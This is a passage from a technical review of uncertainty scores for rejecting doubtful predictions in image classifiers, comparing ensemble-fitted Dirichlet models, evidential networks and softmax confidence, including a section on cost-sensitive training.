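Adding the penalty to the softmax model also improved rejection based on vacuity by 18 points, but worsened rejection based on entropy by almost four points. Hayta and colleagues attribute the improvement for vacuity to the penalty. However, only the models without the penalty used weight decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

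The researchers chose the thresholds using the test labels, so the figures are optimistic for a system that has to fix its threshold beforehand. A target of 99.9% allows only one error per thousand accepted recordings, so a few confident mistakes can greatly reduce coverage. The comparison also omits the largest mean probability, the score that Chow's rule uses.

### A Dirichlet fitted to an ensemble

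Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, avoid evidential training altogether. They train up to 50 ordinary networks from different random seeds and compute the mean μ_k and variance σ_k² of each class's probability across the networks. Each class then gives an estimate of the Dirichlet strength,

μ_k(1 − μ_k)/σ_k² − 1.

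The average of these estimates is S, and the Dirichlet parameters are α_k = μ_k S. Disagreement between the networks therefore lowers the strength.

To decide which predictions to reject, they add up the variances of the class probabilities under the Dirichlet. This total variance equals (1 − Σ_k m_k²)/(S + 1), so it depends on both the mean m and the strength S. Like MPU and vacuity, it ranks (100, 40, 1) as more certain than (10, 1, 1) (0.003 versus 0.022, own calculations).

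Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki tested the score on DermaMNIST, a set of 10,015 skin images in seven classes. They compared the ensemble with two evidential networks. One used expected cross-entropy, softplus evidence and a penalty on the logarithm of the total evidence. The other used expected squared error, exponential evidence and a penalty on the whole Dirichlet. All the models started from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The researchers chose each threshold on separate calibration images, aiming for a selective risk of 10%, and applied it to 1,002 test images. The table gives percentages, and the last three columns are this report's calculations from the published counts and accuracies.

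| Model | Accuracy without rejection | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors rejected | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 79.74 | 70.0 | 10.1 | 65 | 21 |
| Expected cross-entropy | 76.05 | 63.3 | 8.7 | 77 | 24 |
| Expected squared error | 75.15 | 55.8 | 8.6 | 81 | 32 |

The network trained with expected cross-entropy rejected 12 percentage points more of its errors than the ensemble did, and 3 points more of its correct predictions. These results do not support Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki's conclusion that the ensemble's variance separates right from wrong predictions more clearly. The ensemble kept the most images, but much of this higher coverage could come from its higher accuracy before any rejection. The comparison is not entirely fair to the ensemble, since the mistakes that remain in a more accurate model may be harder to spot.

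The researchers also plotted risk against coverage for 50 single networks trained with cross-entropy. At a risk of 10%, coverage ranged from 56.4% to 69.3%. It is unclear how they obtained a variance from one network. One evidential network falls within this range and the other just below it. The ensemble reaches 70%, only slightly better than the best single network, but requires training and running 50 networks. The researchers did not test the ensemble's largest mean probability, so the study cannot show whether the fitted strength improves on the mean.

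Another of their experiments shows why good calibration is not enough for rejecting doubtful predictions. A Dirichlet network trained on CIFAR-100 without a gradually increasing penalty collapsed, giving every class a probability of about 1%. It was right about 1% of the time, while the average strength rose to around ten million. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was only 0.0025, compared with 0.075 for a network that trained successfully. But when all predictions have the same confidence and nearly the same variance, a system has no basis for choosing which ones to reject.

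### Comparisons with softmax confidence

*Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (Tsiligkaridis, 2020) compares the largest mean probability of a Dirichlet network with the largest probability of a softmax network. The Dirichlet network used a loss based on the largest error among the classes rather than expected cross-entropy. Tsiligkaridis also added a confidence network, a small second network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives the true class. The table gives AUROC, in percent, for separating right from wrong predictions.

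| Dataset | Softmax | Dirichlet | Softmax with confidence network | Dirichlet with confidence network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.85 | 92.01 | 91.94 | 93.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.22 | 90.54 | 92.92 | 93.79 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 86.78 | 86.48 | 88.71 | 88.13 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 84.90 | 82.97 | 87.06 | 86.96 |

The Dirichlet network was slightly better on the two datasets with ten classes and worse on the two with more classes. On all but Fashion-MNIST, adding a confidence network to the softmax classifier helped more than switching to a Dirichlet network. This suggests that it is more useful to estimate directly how likely a prediction is to be right.

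Tsiligkaridis puts more weight on AUPR with errors as the positives, which rose from 47.09% to 61.59% on Fashion-MNIST when the Dirichlet replaced the softmax. Part of that gain may reflect a higher error rate, since AUPR with correct predictions as the positives fell slightly, from 99.23% to 99.05%, even though AUROC rose. The paper does not give the error rates needed to check this.

A later evidential comparison looks more favourable. In *Misclassification Risk and Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Classifiers*, Sensoy, Saleki and colleagues (2021) trained LeNet with expected cross-entropy and a penalty on wrong-class evidence, and used entropy to detect errors. AUROC was 97.9% on MNIST, 90% on Fashion-MNIST and 81% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.5%, 82% and 71% for a small softmax network. The CIFAR-10 baseline is weak, since Tsiligkaridis's softmax network reached 89.22% with a different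 architecture and the largest probability as its score. The results therefore don't show an advantage over a good softmax network.

### When some errors cost more than others

Sensoy and colleagues' main subject was unequal costs. Let R_yk be the cost of predicting class k when the true class is y. The expected cost of predicting k is then

Σ_y m_y R_yk.

The system should predict the class with the lowest expected penalty, or reject if rejection has a lower penalty. As before, this choice depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet. Suppose a skin lesion has a 10% probability of being malignant, and the penalty is 50 for a missed cancer and 1 for a false alarm. The expected penalty is 5 for predicting "benign" and 0.9 for predicting "malignant", so the less likely class is the better prediction. If referral to a specialist has a penalty of 0.5, rejection is better than either (own calculations).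 A rule that accepts the most likely class whenever its probability is at least 0.8 would have accepted "benign".

Sensoy and colleagues built the costs into training. They replaced the constant 1 in each Dirichlet parameter with a learned amount γ_k, so that α_k = e_k + γ_k, and kept the sum of the γ_k equal to K. They also added a loss term that multiplies e_k + γ_k by the cost of predicting class k. The γ_k shift the prediction towards less costly classes when evidence is scarce, but with ten classes and 90 units of evidence, they account for only a tenth of the Dirichlet strength (own calculation).

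On CIFAR-10, the researchers assigned a cost of 1 to confusing two animals or two vehicles, 10 to calling an animal a vehicle, and 50 to calling a vehicle an animal. The average cost was 3.54 with their method, 4.7 with an earlier cost-sensitive loss, 5.8 with cross-entropy and 6.1 with ordinary evidential training. These must be averages per mistake. On MNIST, they report 11.16 for cross-entropy with 99% accuracy, but no error there could cost more than 81, so the average per image could be at most about 0.81. Multiplying by the error rates gives a cost per CIFAR-10 image of about 0.9 for their method, 1.3 for the earlier cost-sensitive loss and 1.6 for cross-entropy (own calculations).

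The comparison omits a simpler alternative, which is to train an ordinary classifier and then choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. This needs reliable class probabilities, but a hospital that revised its costs would only have to change the matrix R, whereas it would have to retrain Sensoy and colleagues' network.
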